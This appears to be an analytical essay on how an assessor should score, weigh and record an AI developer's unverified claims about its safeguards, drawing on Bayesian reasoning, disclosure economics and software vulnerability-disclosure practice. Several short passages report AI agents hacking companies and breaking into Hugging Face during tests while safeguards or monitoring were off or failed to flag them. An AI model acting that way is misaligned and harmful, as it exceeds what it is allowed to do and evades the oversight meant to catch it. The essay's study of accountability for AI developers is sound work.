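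### Developer D under four rules

Suppose the assessor scores each of D's two safeguards out of 10 and gives full marks for a published description. To see what different rules reward, imagine knowing the truth about D and three other developers. D has both safeguards and claims them only in a private email. E has the same safeguards and has published a description of each. F has neither safeguard but sends the same email as D. G has neither and doesn't reply.

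| Rule for private claims | D: has both, sends an email | E: has both, publishes | F: has neither, sends an email | G: has neither, says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Full credit | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Half credit | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Separate column | 0, plus two unverified claims | 20 | 0, plus two unverified claims | 0 |

D and F get the same result under every rule because they sent the assessor identical emails, and no scoring rule can show which one is true. The rules differ only in how they handle that uncertainty and in what they encourage the developers to do next.

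Giving no credit puts an honest D level with G, which has done nothing. That is unfair to D, but D can fix it by publishing, which would gain it 20 points. Full credit treats D fairly but rewards F for lying. It also gives D no reason to publish, and E no benefit for the trouble and legal risk of having published. If the assessor scored developers this way every year, E might reasonably stop publishing.

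Half credit for a private claim cuts D's gain from publishing to 10 points and gives F 10 points for a false email. It also makes scores ambiguous, because a developer with a score of 10 may have published one safeguard and not mentioned the other, or published nothing and privately claimed both. And the assessor has no good reason to choose half. The likelihood that an unsupported claim is true belongs in a probability estimate, and it will vary with the developer and the safeguard.

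A separate column keeps the score at zero and records the claims beside it. D still gains 20 points by publishing, and readers can see that D and F have answered while G has not. The institute's winter grading sheet did something a little like this by putting the words "Company Survey" next to xAI's claim about external testers. But the experts then combined all the evidence into one grade, so the headline result didn't show the distinction.

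A developer can fill the column with almost no effort, so the assessor has to prevent it from becoming a second score. The assessor should quote each claim with its date, note any evidence offered, and give no total. If D refuses to let the assessor print its claims, the assessor can record only that D replied. D then benefits less from its email, which seems right when readers can't read it.

E's 20 points also need a caveat, because publishing a claim does not verify it. F could put its false claims on a website instead of in an email, though this would be riskier because employees, customers and rivals would see them. F may also face a legal penalty. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. An assessor can reduce the problem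 further by splitting the ten points for each safeguard, giving E five for a specific description and the other five only for published evidence that the safeguard works.

### Disclosure is not the same as safety

The best argument for counting only public evidence is that companies respond to it. The disclosures of 2024 and the new statements in 2025 about protecting weights are strong evidence of this. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, similarly said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute's survey was affecting companies' internal discussions and that few had wanted to take part at first. He is not a neutral judge of his own institute's work, but participation has grown.

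A public record also lets readers see when a company becomes more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in the 2024 transparency index but disclosed no provider in 2025. If it had instead given the name to the index team in confidence, readers could not have known whether it stopped doing so in 2025.

The effect on disclosure has limits. The number of companies writing their own reports for the transparency index halved between 2024 and 2025, and seven of the nine companies that the team scored in both years got lower marks. The two years' scores aren't directly comparable, because the team had made several indicators stricter and left only nine of the 100 unchanged. Still, some companies are evidently willing to accept a low score. In 2025, reports that companies wrote scored about twice as high as those the team compiled, but this gap exaggerates the effect of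 taking part. The companies that wrote reports were probably more open to begin with, since they averaged 4.6 points on six indicators that depend on publicly available material, while the others averaged 3.5.

The main objection is that a score based on disclosure can rise without anyone becoming safer. In the transparency index, for example, a company can earn points for disclosing unflattering facts. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues noted that several developers of open-weight models had missed points on safeguards because they did not explicitly state that they had built none into the model. Awarding points for that admission is reasonable in an index of transparency but would make no sense in a measure of safety.

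IBM deserves credit for its openness, but its winning score in the 2025 index likewise doesn't show that its models are safer than Anthropic's. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while Anthropic scored less than half that. The points covered matters such as water use and the organisation chart, and almost every IBM disclosure followed the format of the examples the team had supplied. Anthropic came first in the institute's safety index, which did not cover IBM.

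Readers are more likely to make this mistake when a rating has "safety" in its name. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing overall grades in the summer of 2026, and most people will take an F to mean that a company is unsafe. The institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. Mistral objected to Axios that the index penalises companies that release their weights, since their customers can add safeguards suited to their needs. The argument has some force, because a review of Mistral's documents would miss any safeguards that customers add, but customers may not add them.

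How much a disclosure score reveals about safety depends on what the company left out. Eight of 13 companies described how they protect their weights, so D's silence on the subject is at least slightly suspicious. The assessor learns nothing from silence about the exact phrases that trigger a filter, because a careful developer would keep those secret too. The assessor can make the score more meaningful by choosing items that a well-run company could safely publish, such as the date a filter came into use and the products it covers. SaferAI uses the same idea to defend its criteria.

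For D, the fairest choice is to base the score on public evidence, call it a disclosure score, and print D's claims next to it. Credit rating agencies similarly label some of their ratings as based on public information. The entry could read:

> Disclosure of two safeguards: 0 out of 20. This score measures what D has published, so it does not mean that the safeguards are missing. Unverified claims: D told us by email in January that it filters requests about biological weapons and protects its model's weights against theft by insiders, but it provided no evidence for either claim.

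D could quickly earn half of the 20 points by publishing a page that states which products the filter covers, which groups of staff can reach the weights and who approves their access. The page would not need to explain how to get past either safeguard. The other half would take longer, because D would need to publish evidence that the safeguards work.

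## How far an unsupported assurance should move an estimate

A disclosure score can leave out Developer D's email, but anyone estimating the risk from D's model has to decide how much weight to give it. The email is some evidence that D has a filter, because a developer with a filter is probably more likely to send such an email than a developer without one. How much the email should change the estimate depends on how much more likely the developer with a filter is to send it.

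### Bayes' rule applied to D's email

Bayes' rule gives the change in belief that a piece of evidence justifies. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

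This example covers only D's filter. Suppose that before reading the email, the assessor thinks the filter is as likely to exist as not. This starting belief, or prior, is a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often developers send such emails truthfully.

D's email is vague. Suppose a developer with a filter would send it with probability 0.9, and a developer without one would send it with probability 0.6, through wishful thinking, confusion or dishonesty. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the odds that the filter exists rise from 1 to 1.5, and the assessor's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

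Now suppose D had named the date the filter went live and the team that runs it, and had let the assessor publish both. A false claim would then be risky, because any member of that team could contradict it. Perhaps a developer with a filter would give these details with probability 0.7, and a developer without one with probability 0.07. The first figure is not higher because some honest companies prefer to give no details. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and the assessor's belief that the filter exists rises to about 0.91. Honest developers are less likely to make the specific claim than the vague one, but dishonest developers are far less likely to make it, so it is much stronger evidence.

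Suppose also that the chance of serious misuse over the next year is 0.2% with the filter and 1% without it. The expected risk is the average of the two, weighted by how likely the assessor thinks it is that the filter exists. It starts at 0.60%, falls to 0.52% after the vague email, and would fall to about 0.27% after the specific claim. A third of that 0.27% comes from the one chance in 11 that D has no filter.

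### Four questions in one assurance

The calculation assumed that if the filter exists, it cuts the risk to 0.2%. D's email doesn't establish that. An assurance such as "we have a filter" doesn't distinguish between four questions: whether the safeguard exists, what it covers, whether it works, and whether it will stay in place.

Events in 2026 showed that a developer can have a safeguard that does not cover every use of a model, or that does not work. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests run without the monitoring and classifiers that the company uses on public versions. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing.

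Assessors can easily overlook whether a safeguard will last, because an assurance describes the safeguard on the day the developer writes it. If there is a 1% chance each month that the developer removes a filter or switches it off by accident, the chance of this happening within a year is about 11%.

The assessor can give each question its own probability. Suppose D's filter, if it exists, has a 0.7 chance of covering all the routes that matter. If it covers them, it has a 0.6 chance of working well, and if it works well, a 0.9 chance of staying in place for the year. The assessor multiplies these three to get 0.378, and multiplies that by the probability that the filter exists. With a prior of 0.5, the chance that D has the protection it needs is about 0.19, and the expected risk is 0.85%.

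On these assumptions, the vague email lowers the risk only to 0.82%, and the specific claim lowers it to 0.73%. Even proof that the filter exists would leave it at 0.70%. These figures are somewhat too high because they rest on the assumption that a filter with any gap is worthless, when a partial filter still stops some misuse. They still suggest that an assessor with one follow-up question should ask D about coverage or test results instead of asking it to repeat that the filter is real.

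### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when the recipient cannot check it and the sender loses nothing by sending it, even if it is false. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. They found that when the two have different interests, the sender divides the range of possible facts into bands and reports only which band the truth falls in. This result holds in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour.

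In a simple model, a filter's strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The assessor wants an accurate estimate, the developer wants one 10 points too high, and each dislikes large misses from their target much more than small ones. If the assessor believed exact figures, the developer would add 10 to the true figure. The assessor would learn to subtract 10, the developer would then add 20, and exact figures would soon mean nothing.

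Two vague words can still carry information. Suppose filter strength runs from 0 to 100 and developers want the assessor's estimate to be 10 points above the truth. They call a filter "basic" if its strength is below 30 and "strong" if it is above, and the assessor reads the words as 15 and 65, the midpoints of the two bands. A developer whose filter is exactly 30 wants an estimate of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either word. A developer whose filter is 20 wants an estimate of 30, so it does better by calling the filter basic. But if developers wanted estimates 25 or more points above the truth, even these two words would carry no information.

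Sobel and Crawford showed that, under some assumptions, messages can be more informative when the sender's and receiver's preferences are closer. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but reveals nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed.

D may be close to the bad extreme. In the example, D admits to a basic filter only because it doesn't want the estimate to be too high. A company facing a public safety review probably wants the lowest possible risk estimate whatever the truth. If nothing deterred D from lying, it would always send the most reassuring message, and the likelihood ratio would be 1. The 1.5 in the example therefore assumes that something deters D from lying. That seems reasonable, since many employees dislike lying and D would suffer if someone used its model in an attack, but it is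 an assumption about D's staff and incentives.

Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end, senders can withhold information but cannot lie, because the receiver can verify whatever they disclose. Where a claim falls between the two depends largely on whether anyone could show it to be false. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) contrasts a seller who states a diamond's weight with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A buyer can weigh the diamond, but the doctor's claim is hard to verify, mainly because it is unclear what "best" means. A developer's claim that its filter is "robust" is hard to verify for the same reason.

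Even a specific claim is less convincing when the developer asks not to be quoted, whether or not it has a good reason for asking. If D gave the date and the team's name in confidence, no member of that team would see the statement and contradict it, and legal penalties for false statements might be harder to apply. The assessor might then think that a developer without a filter would make the claim with probability 0.2 instead of 0.07. The likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 3.5, and the assessor's belief that D has a filter would rise only to 0.78.

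### When silence is bad news

D could have sent something that the assessor could check. For senders in that position, economic theory takes a much harsher view of silence.

Grossman imagines a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can state the number on the label, but can't lie. If the seller writes "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the box has no label, the buyer concludes it is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason like this does best by stating the full number.

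Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but not misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

Economists call this process unravelling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith's slides for a Stanford course, gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers will assume that the others average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing too, which lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45. This continues until only those with the lowest grades have nothing to gain by revealing them.

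D's reply may count as silence under this theory. Grossman points out that when a seller could guarantee a claim at no cost but doesn't, buyers treat the claim as if the seller had said nothing. D's email answered almost none of the questions in the assessor's letter, and the assessor has to weigh those omissions along with what D said.

Suppose the probability of such an uninformative reply to those questions is 0.3 from a developer with a filter, which would usually answer at least one of them, and 0.5 from a developer without a filter. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6, so the assessor's belief that the filter exists falls from 0.5 to about 0.38. On the simpler version of the calculation, the expected risk rises from 0.60% to 0.70%. An assurance can therefore make an assessor more worried if the developer could easily have said more.

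### Why a good developer might stay silent

The weak point of that argument is its assumption that D could easily have said more. Unravelling works only if disclosure is free and the audience knows that the sender has the information. Economists soon worked out what happens when either condition fails.

In a model that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983, disclosure has a cost. Smith derives the result that firms disclose only if the truth exceeds what outsiders assume about silent firms by more than that cost. If filter strengths are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and describing a filter costs its developer the equivalent of 15 points, developers with filters above 30 will disclose. The silent ones then average 15, so a developer at exactly 30 would gain 15 points by disclosing, which only offsets the cost. If the cost rises to 40 points, only developers above 80 disclose and the silent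 ones average 40. At 50 or more nobody discloses, so an assessor can infer nothing from a developer's silence.

Some details are more harmful to disclose than others. Disclosing when D's filter went live would do almost no harm, so leaving out the date is a bad sign. Leaving out what triggers the filter is less of a bad sign, because disclosing that would do a lot of harm.

Smith notes that critics of the model question its assumption that disclosure costs every firm the same amount. The equivalent assumption is probably wrong for safeguards, because describing a brittle filter may help an attacker more than describing a strong one. If so, developers with brittle filters have more reason to keep quiet, and silence about technical details is slightly stronger evidence that a safeguard is weak than the model implies.

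In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers also withhold information that competitors couldn't exploit. One of his explanations is that outsiders may not know whether a manager has the information, and a manager who lacks it can't credibly prove that. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for those who know nothing. Suppose one developer in five doesn't know how strong its filter is. On the same scale of 0 to 100, developers who do know will disclose only results above about 31, and 31 is also the right estimate for a silent developer, compared with zero if assessors were sure that every developer knew its filter's strength.

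The two explanations for D's silence apply to different questions. D must know whether it has a filter, so ignorance can't explain silence about that. But it may well not know how often the filter fails, or whether the filter covers every internal route. Anthropic, for example, did not notice for months that its classifiers were off on its contractor platforms. An employee who answers an assessor's email may also know less than the engineers do.

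Dye's model is too favorable to D in one respect. It assumes that an uninformed manager's firm is average, but a filter that its developer has never tested is probably worse than average, because engineers find holes by testing. An assessor who learns that D has no test results should therefore lower the estimate that the filter works, even though D has hidden nothing.

### An experiment on reading silence

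People may also fail to draw the sceptical conclusion when it is justified. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a two-player game. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could either report it truthfully or send nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess, whatever the true number was.

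Reporting was free, and both players knew that the sender had seen the number, so the usual excuses for silence did not apply. In theory every sender with a 2 or more should report it, and a guesser who receives nothing should guess 1. A guesser who ignores the sender's motives would guess 3, the average of all five numbers. If senders hide every 1 and 2 and report the rest, the right guess after silence is 1.5, the average of the two hidden numbers.

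Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected guessers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many guessers were not sceptical enough about missing numbers. Senders therefore benefited from hiding low numbers, and they seem to have understood this.

A laboratory game with small numbers is very different from a dispute over AI safeguards, where silence can have innocent causes and professional assessors have more time to think. But feedback mattered most in the experiment, and assessors rarely get it. An assessor who gives D the benefit of the doubt may never find out whether D had a filter, and may therefore make the same mistake with the next developer.

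### Choosing a prior

The assessor's prior belief can affect the estimate more than the email does. The table shows how strongly the assessor believes that D has a filter, with the expected risk in brackets. It uses the simpler calculation, which assumes that if the filter exists, it works.

| Before D's reply | After the vague email | After the specific claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (0.84%) | 0.27 (0.78%) | 0.71 (0.43%) |
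| 0.5 (0.60%) | 0.60 (0.52%) | 0.91 (0.27%) |
| 0.8 (0.36%) | 0.86 (0.31%) | 0.98 (0.22%) |

An assessor who starts at 0.2 and receives the vague email still thinks the risk is more than twice as high as one who starts at 0.8 and receives nothing. Starting at 0.5 is as much a judgement as starting at any other number, so it doesn't stop the result from depending on the assessor's starting estimate.

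An assessor can start with other developers' practices when setting a prior for D's protection against insiders. In the 2025 transparency index, eight of 13 companies disclosed measures against theft of their models' weights. D was one of the five that disclosed nothing, so its prior should be the share of those five that have such measures, not the overall disclosure rate of about 0.6. If ten of the 13 had measures, including all eight that disclosed them, then two of the five silent companies did, and the prior would be 0.4. If 12 had them, it would be 0.8. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer to the truth.

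D's record can affect both the prior and the likelihood ratio, and an assessor should keep the two effects separate. A history of building safeguards on time is a reason to raise the prior. If D's past statements about its safeguards were accurate, that is a reason to raise the likelihood ratio, because it suggests D is less likely to give a false assurance. Using the same past episode to raise both would count it twice, unless it provides separate evidence for each.

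A short record should not move either figure far. If outsiders have checked four of D's earlier assurances and confirmed three, a common rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives four out of six, or about 0.67, instead of 0.75. The outsiders may also have chosen claims that were easy to check.

An assessor can learn more from a developer's candour about failures than from a run of good news. Smith observes that managers often disclose bad news, and that the standard models can't explain how often they do. Managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear lawsuits if they delay. A developer that reports its failures gives an assessor some reason to believe its next assurance, though it also shows that its safeguards can fail.

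Evidence about the whole industry can shift a prior too. On 29 September 2026 Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, spoke to reporters in Washington about safety inside AI companies. Gioino reported on 2 October that Chan had said models in the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". According to the article's summary, this had happened many times. Chan also said that running models with cybersecurity safeguards off was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, but did not say which ones.

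An assessor can't use these statements to set a prior for how often internal safeguards are missing, because Chan gave no count of companies or models and the incidents are a selected sample. The general point is still credible, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged running tests without safeguards. OpenAI said it had intentionally not enabled them in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

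The statements are a good reason to doubt that a safeguard on D's public product also covers the copies that D's own staff use. They are only weak evidence about whether D filters requests to its public product, since companies that switched off safeguards in internal tests still used them on public versions. If the assessor's estimate has to include misuse by insiders, the 0.7 chance of adequate coverage looks too high. Lowering it to 0.4 would raise the expected risk after the vague email from 0.82% to 0.90%.

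Assessors will disagree about such figures, and giving them to two decimal places can make a guess look like a measurement. It is more honest for assessors to publish a range of priors with the resulting estimates, as in the table, and to say which prior they find most plausible.

### Hearing mostly from developers with good news

An assessor who writes to several developers will receive more replies from those with something favourable to report. Suppose ten developers have published nothing about a filter and five of them have one. If the figures for the vague email apply, between four and five of the developers with filters will send an assurance, and so will three of those without. About 60% of the assurances will be true, which matches the result from Bayes' rule.

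The assessor should also lower the estimate for developers that send nothing, from 0.5 to 0.2, because only one in five of them has a filter. An assessor who raises the estimate for each developer that replies but leaves the silent ones at 0.5 will conclude that nearly six of the ten have filters, when five do. The error grows if the assessor writes only to developers known to be cooperative, because the assessor then never learns which developers would not have replied.

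Repeated assurances cause a similar problem within one company. If D's head of policy, its head of security and three engineers all say that the filter exists, applying the factor of 1.5 once for each person would raise the assessor's belief to 0.88. That would be right only if the five spoke independently. If they are repeating a line that D's lawyers approved, the other four assurances add almost nothing to the first.

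Developers can also choose which evidence to send. Milgrom considers a salesman with many pieces of data and a buyer who has time for only a few. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those reported.

Selective reporting can have a large effect even when every reported figure is true. Suppose a developer has run 20 tests of its filter, with scores spread evenly at random between 0 and 100, and sends the assessor the best three. Those three will average about 90, although the filter's average score is 50. If the developer had run only three tests and sent them all, their average would be a rough but fair guide to the filter's performance. The assessor can't tell from the scores alone which of these happened, so the assessor should use the follow-up letter to ask how many tests the developer ran and how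 it chose the ones it sent.

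## How security researchers record a vendor's denial

Security researchers often report a flaw to a vendor, the company or project behind the software, and hear back that the flaw doesn't exist or does no harm. They handle these disagreements with deadlines and standard forms, so a vendor can put its denial on record but can't use it to stop publication. An assessor holding an email like Developer D's can borrow some of these practices.

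### Deadlines that run without agreement

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the vendor time to fix it before publishing the details. Google's researchers used to let vendors decide how much time they needed. Many fixes then took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products. The team now sets the deadline itself. Its *90+30 policy* gives vendors 90 days to release a fix and users another 30 days to install it.

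| What the vendor does | When the team publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Releases a fix within 90 days | 30 days after the fix |
| Promises a fix within a further 14 days, and delivers it | Day 120 at the latest |
| Releases no fix and promises none in time | Day 90 |

If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90, with a possible three-day extension.

Vendors nearly always meet these deadlines. Of 1,927 flaws that the team reported between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the 14-day extension. The team published the other 60 without a fix.

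If a vendor calls a report invalid or refuses to fix the flaw, Google Project Zero stops waiting for the disclosure deadline. It publishes the details, labels the report "WontFix" and adds its own technical assessment of the vendor's response. A vendor that wrongly dismisses a serious flaw therefore exposes its own customers to attack, so a denial carries risk for the vendor. Project Zero says that vendors have assessed its reports more carefully as a result. D takes no comparable risk by sending its email.

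Since July 2025 the team has also announced each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement names the vendor, the product and the deadline but contains no technical details that would help an attacker (Willis, 2025). On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six reports that had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them for Google's own Android and Pixel products. An assessor could similarly announce that it has asked D about two safeguards and say when the answer is due. D might complain that the announcement hints at a problem, but it would reveal nothing about how either safeguard works.

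D doesn't need 90 days, because answering a letter takes less time than repairing software. But if the assessor had found a way past D's filter, D would need time to repair it, and a deadline closer to Google's would make sense.

### The vendor's statement beside the coordinator's finding

A flaw in a widely used technique can affect dozens of vendors, and they may disagree about it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University handles many of these cases. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC makes a flaw public 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, although it can move the date if, for example, attacks have begun. Before then, it asks each vendor whether the flaw is real and asks any vendor that thinks it isn't to explain why.

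The published note has a separate record for each vendor, with a status that CERT/CC initially sets to Unknown. CERT/CC changes the status to Affected if it has strong evidence, such as first-hand knowledge or an admission. It changes the status to Not Affected on the vendor's word alone, unless it has strong evidence to the contrary. It prints the vendor's statement verbatim and can add its own comment in a separate field. The record also shows when CERT/CC notified the vendor, when the vendor first made a statement and when the information last changed.

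CERT/CC's *VPN applications insecurely store session cookies* (2019) records how vendors responded to a reported flaw. Some VPN applications, which create a secure connection to another network, kept session cookies, the tokens that keep a user logged in, where an attacker on the user's computer could copy them. CERT/CC listed Cisco as Affected and printed its objection that its software needed the cookies in memory to restore interrupted connections, so it did not consider this an unwarranted exposure. F5 Networks sent no statement, and CERT/CC noted that the company had known about its memory problem since 2013. Zscaler replied a week after publication that other protections, including checks on the user's hardware, made it impractical to use a stolen cookie on another machine, and CERT/CC marked it Not Affected.

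Zscaler's reply is the closest to D's email because it also relied on existing safeguards. But Zscaler publicly named the protections and the software versions it had checked, so a researcher with the software could test the claim. The same note lists Check Point and Sophos as Not Affected without a statement from either, and a hurried reader could easily mistake those entries for CERT/CC's own findings.

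Vendors can add a statement after publication, and CERT/CC revises its notes as it receives new information. It also keeps a record of notes it withdraws. Its *Vulnerability Notes Database* still lists an August 2026 note about a Calix router under its original number, with "Retraction of" added to the title.

### Disputed entries in the CVE catalogue

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that people know they are discussing the same one. About 500 organisations can add entries, many of them vendors describing flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give such a vendor the first chance to decide whether a report about its product deserves an entry. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines or fails to answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the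 programme decides instead. Under the rules, an organisation that can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort should create the entry.

Anyone can dispute a CVE entry, including the vendor, another company or an independent researcher. The original procedure required the objector to send written reasons to the organisation responsible for the entry, and recommended including evidence such as engineering findings (CVE Program, 2022). That organisation had three working days to acknowledge the dispute and normally five more to decide it. Either side could then appeal to higher bodies. If the vendor and the researcher contradicted each other and neither could prove its case, the entry could stay in the catalogue with a "disputed" tag. The programme revised the procedure in July 2025 because many people had found it complex and opaque (CVE Program, *CVE Announce*, 2025).

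Under the current rules, whoever adds the tag must explain it in the entry, and programme members who display the entry must show the explanation too. The responsible organisation can later correct the entry or reject it with a stated reason.

Few CVE entries are tagged as disputed. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE board, counted 120 disputed entries among 40,480 records for 2025. He found only 18 that the programme had rejected after a dispute. Most entries may be sound, but Beardsley also suggests that disputing one may be too much trouble for most people.

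The CVE Program's board has debated whether disputes should stay open indefinitely. *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* records a suggestion that a group with several perspectives should make final decisions, and a reply that readers gain more from seeing both sides. At another meeting, the board considered recording separately whether anyone had validated an entry and whether anyone disputed it. An assessor needs the same distinction. D's claims are unverified, but a "disputed" tag would be wrong because D's email does not dispute the finding that D has published no evidence.

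### VEX and its five reasons

A flaw in one component may have no effect on many of the products that contain it. Vendors can report this in the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), a machine-readable format developed through a US government project with the software industry. Each VEX statement identifies a flaw, a product and one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. A vendor that chooses "not affected" has to write an explanation or select one of five standard reasons:

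- The product does not contain the component.
- The product contains the component but not the vulnerable code.
- The product never runs the vulnerable code.
- An attacker cannot control the vulnerable code.
- Built-in mitigations already exist.

In 2022 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) limited the last reason to protections that attackers can't subvert, that users can't switch off, and that completely prevent exploitation by known methods.

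Vendors write most VEX statements, but researchers and other third parties can write them too, so each document names its author. An author who changes a statement issues a new version with a new date. The format doesn't require proof, so a reader who doubts a statement has to test the product or find someone who has.

Readers also have to find the statement, which may be on a different website from the CVE entry. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a trial planned for April to July 2026 that would let six vendors, including Microsoft and Oracle, add their own products' status to CVE entries about other suppliers' components.

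### Oracle's denial in 2025

A year before that trial, Oracle was in a dispute that was largely about the name of a product. On 20 March 2025, someone using the name rose87168 offered to sell six million records, supposedly taken from the login servers of Oracle's cloud service. Oracle told the security news site BleepingComputer, "There has been no breach of Oracle Cloud", and said the published credentials were not for that service.

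Outsiders soon found evidence that was hard to reconcile with a simple denial. The seller had apparently placed a text file with their email address on an Oracle login server, and the Internet Archive had a copy. BleepingComputer then sent samples of the data to companies that appeared in it, and several confirmed that the names and email addresses were genuine. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, pointed out that Oracle had renamed some of its older cloud services "Oracle Classic". If the hacker had broken into those, Oracle's statement about "Oracle Cloud" could be literally true.

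On 2 April Bloomberg reported that Oracle had privately told some customers that a hacker had stolen old login credentials. Oracle reportedly said the affected system had been out of use for eight years, but one of Bloomberg's sources said some of the credentials dated from 2024. About a week later Oracle wrote to customers that a hacker had taken user names from "two obsolete servers". It said that these had never been part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its current service, and that the passwords on them were unusable because it had encrypted or hashed them. CISA advised organisations to reset passwords that might be at risk, while noting that nobody had confirmed the scope of the incident.

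VEX covers flaws rather than breaches, but a product field like the one in VEX would have helped in Oracle's case. Oracle would have had to say which servers its denial covered, and customers could have asked about the rest. The private notices also changed the meaning of the public denial, so an assessor should ask a developer whether it has told customers or regulators anything different.

The outsiders made progress because Oracle's customers could recognise their own data. Nobody outside D is in a similar position to confirm or refute its claim about insiders.

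### Developer D's claims in VEX form

VEX statements are about flaws, so the assessor first has to describe each missing safeguard as an exploitable weakness. D's email then supplies only part of each entry.

| Field | Filter | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Users can get the model's help with biological weapons | An insider can copy the model's weights |
| Product | D's newest model; D has not said which apps or internal copies | D's newest model; D has not said which storage systems or copies |
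| Status | Not affected | Not affected |
| Reason | Built-in mitigations already exist | Built-in mitigations already exist |
| Author and date | Developer D, January | Developer D, January |

The product field would require the most work. D would need to list its public app, the interface that other companies use to build on the model, the copies its own staff run and any platforms for contractors, and give a status for each. It could choose "under investigation" where it didn't know. A developer might notice a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, because someone would have to check before filling in that line.

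D probably couldn't give the stated reason honestly. CISA's definition requires complete protection against known methods, and people keep finding ways past AI filters. D's own engineers can presumably also switch the filter off. D would have to choose "affected" and say what users should do, which is odd for a filter that stops most attempts. An assessor adapting the format should add a fifth status, "partly mitigated", and ask how often attempts got through in testing.

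The entry about the weights has a similar problem. If D's security standard excludes some insiders, as Anthropic's does, D can't claim to be unaffected by theft by those people unless it protects against them in some other way. It would have to say which insiders the standard excludes.

None of this proves that the safeguards exist, but a false entry would be riskier for D than a false email, because it would be specific and public.

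### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers can usually settle a dispute about a software flaw by sending the vendor a short program that triggers it. Anyone with the same version of the software can run the program and see the result, so a false denial may soon be exposed. This is probably one reason CERT/CC takes a vendor's word for "Not Affected". An assessor should not copy that default for the security of model weights, because outsiders can't test it and a false answer could go undetected for years.

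The filter is easier to test, but its adequacy is a matter of degree. If it stops 99% of harmful requests, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Whether that is good enough depends on how much one answer helps the user, whether D notices the failed attempts and closes the account, and how much risk is acceptable. Assessors who accept the same test results could therefore disagree about whether the filter is adequate.

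Under the CVE rules, organisations can't refuse an entry solely because the product uses AI. But getting past a security product's "inherently imperfect" detection method does not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Most prompts that evade a model's filter would therefore probably not qualify for an entry. The flag that switched off Anthropic's classifiers is closer to an ordinary flaw, because engineers could identify and correct it.

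AI software also has plenty of ordinary flaws, which the existing system can handle. In September 2026, for instance, CERT/CC published a note about a Hugging Face software library that saved remote code to the user's disk before checking for consent.

A software patch often settles the dispute, but a change to a filter may block one trick and leave close variants working. A new version of the model can also behave differently behind the same filter. An entry about D's filter should therefore name the model version and expire when D replaces that version.

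### Reporting flaws in AI systems

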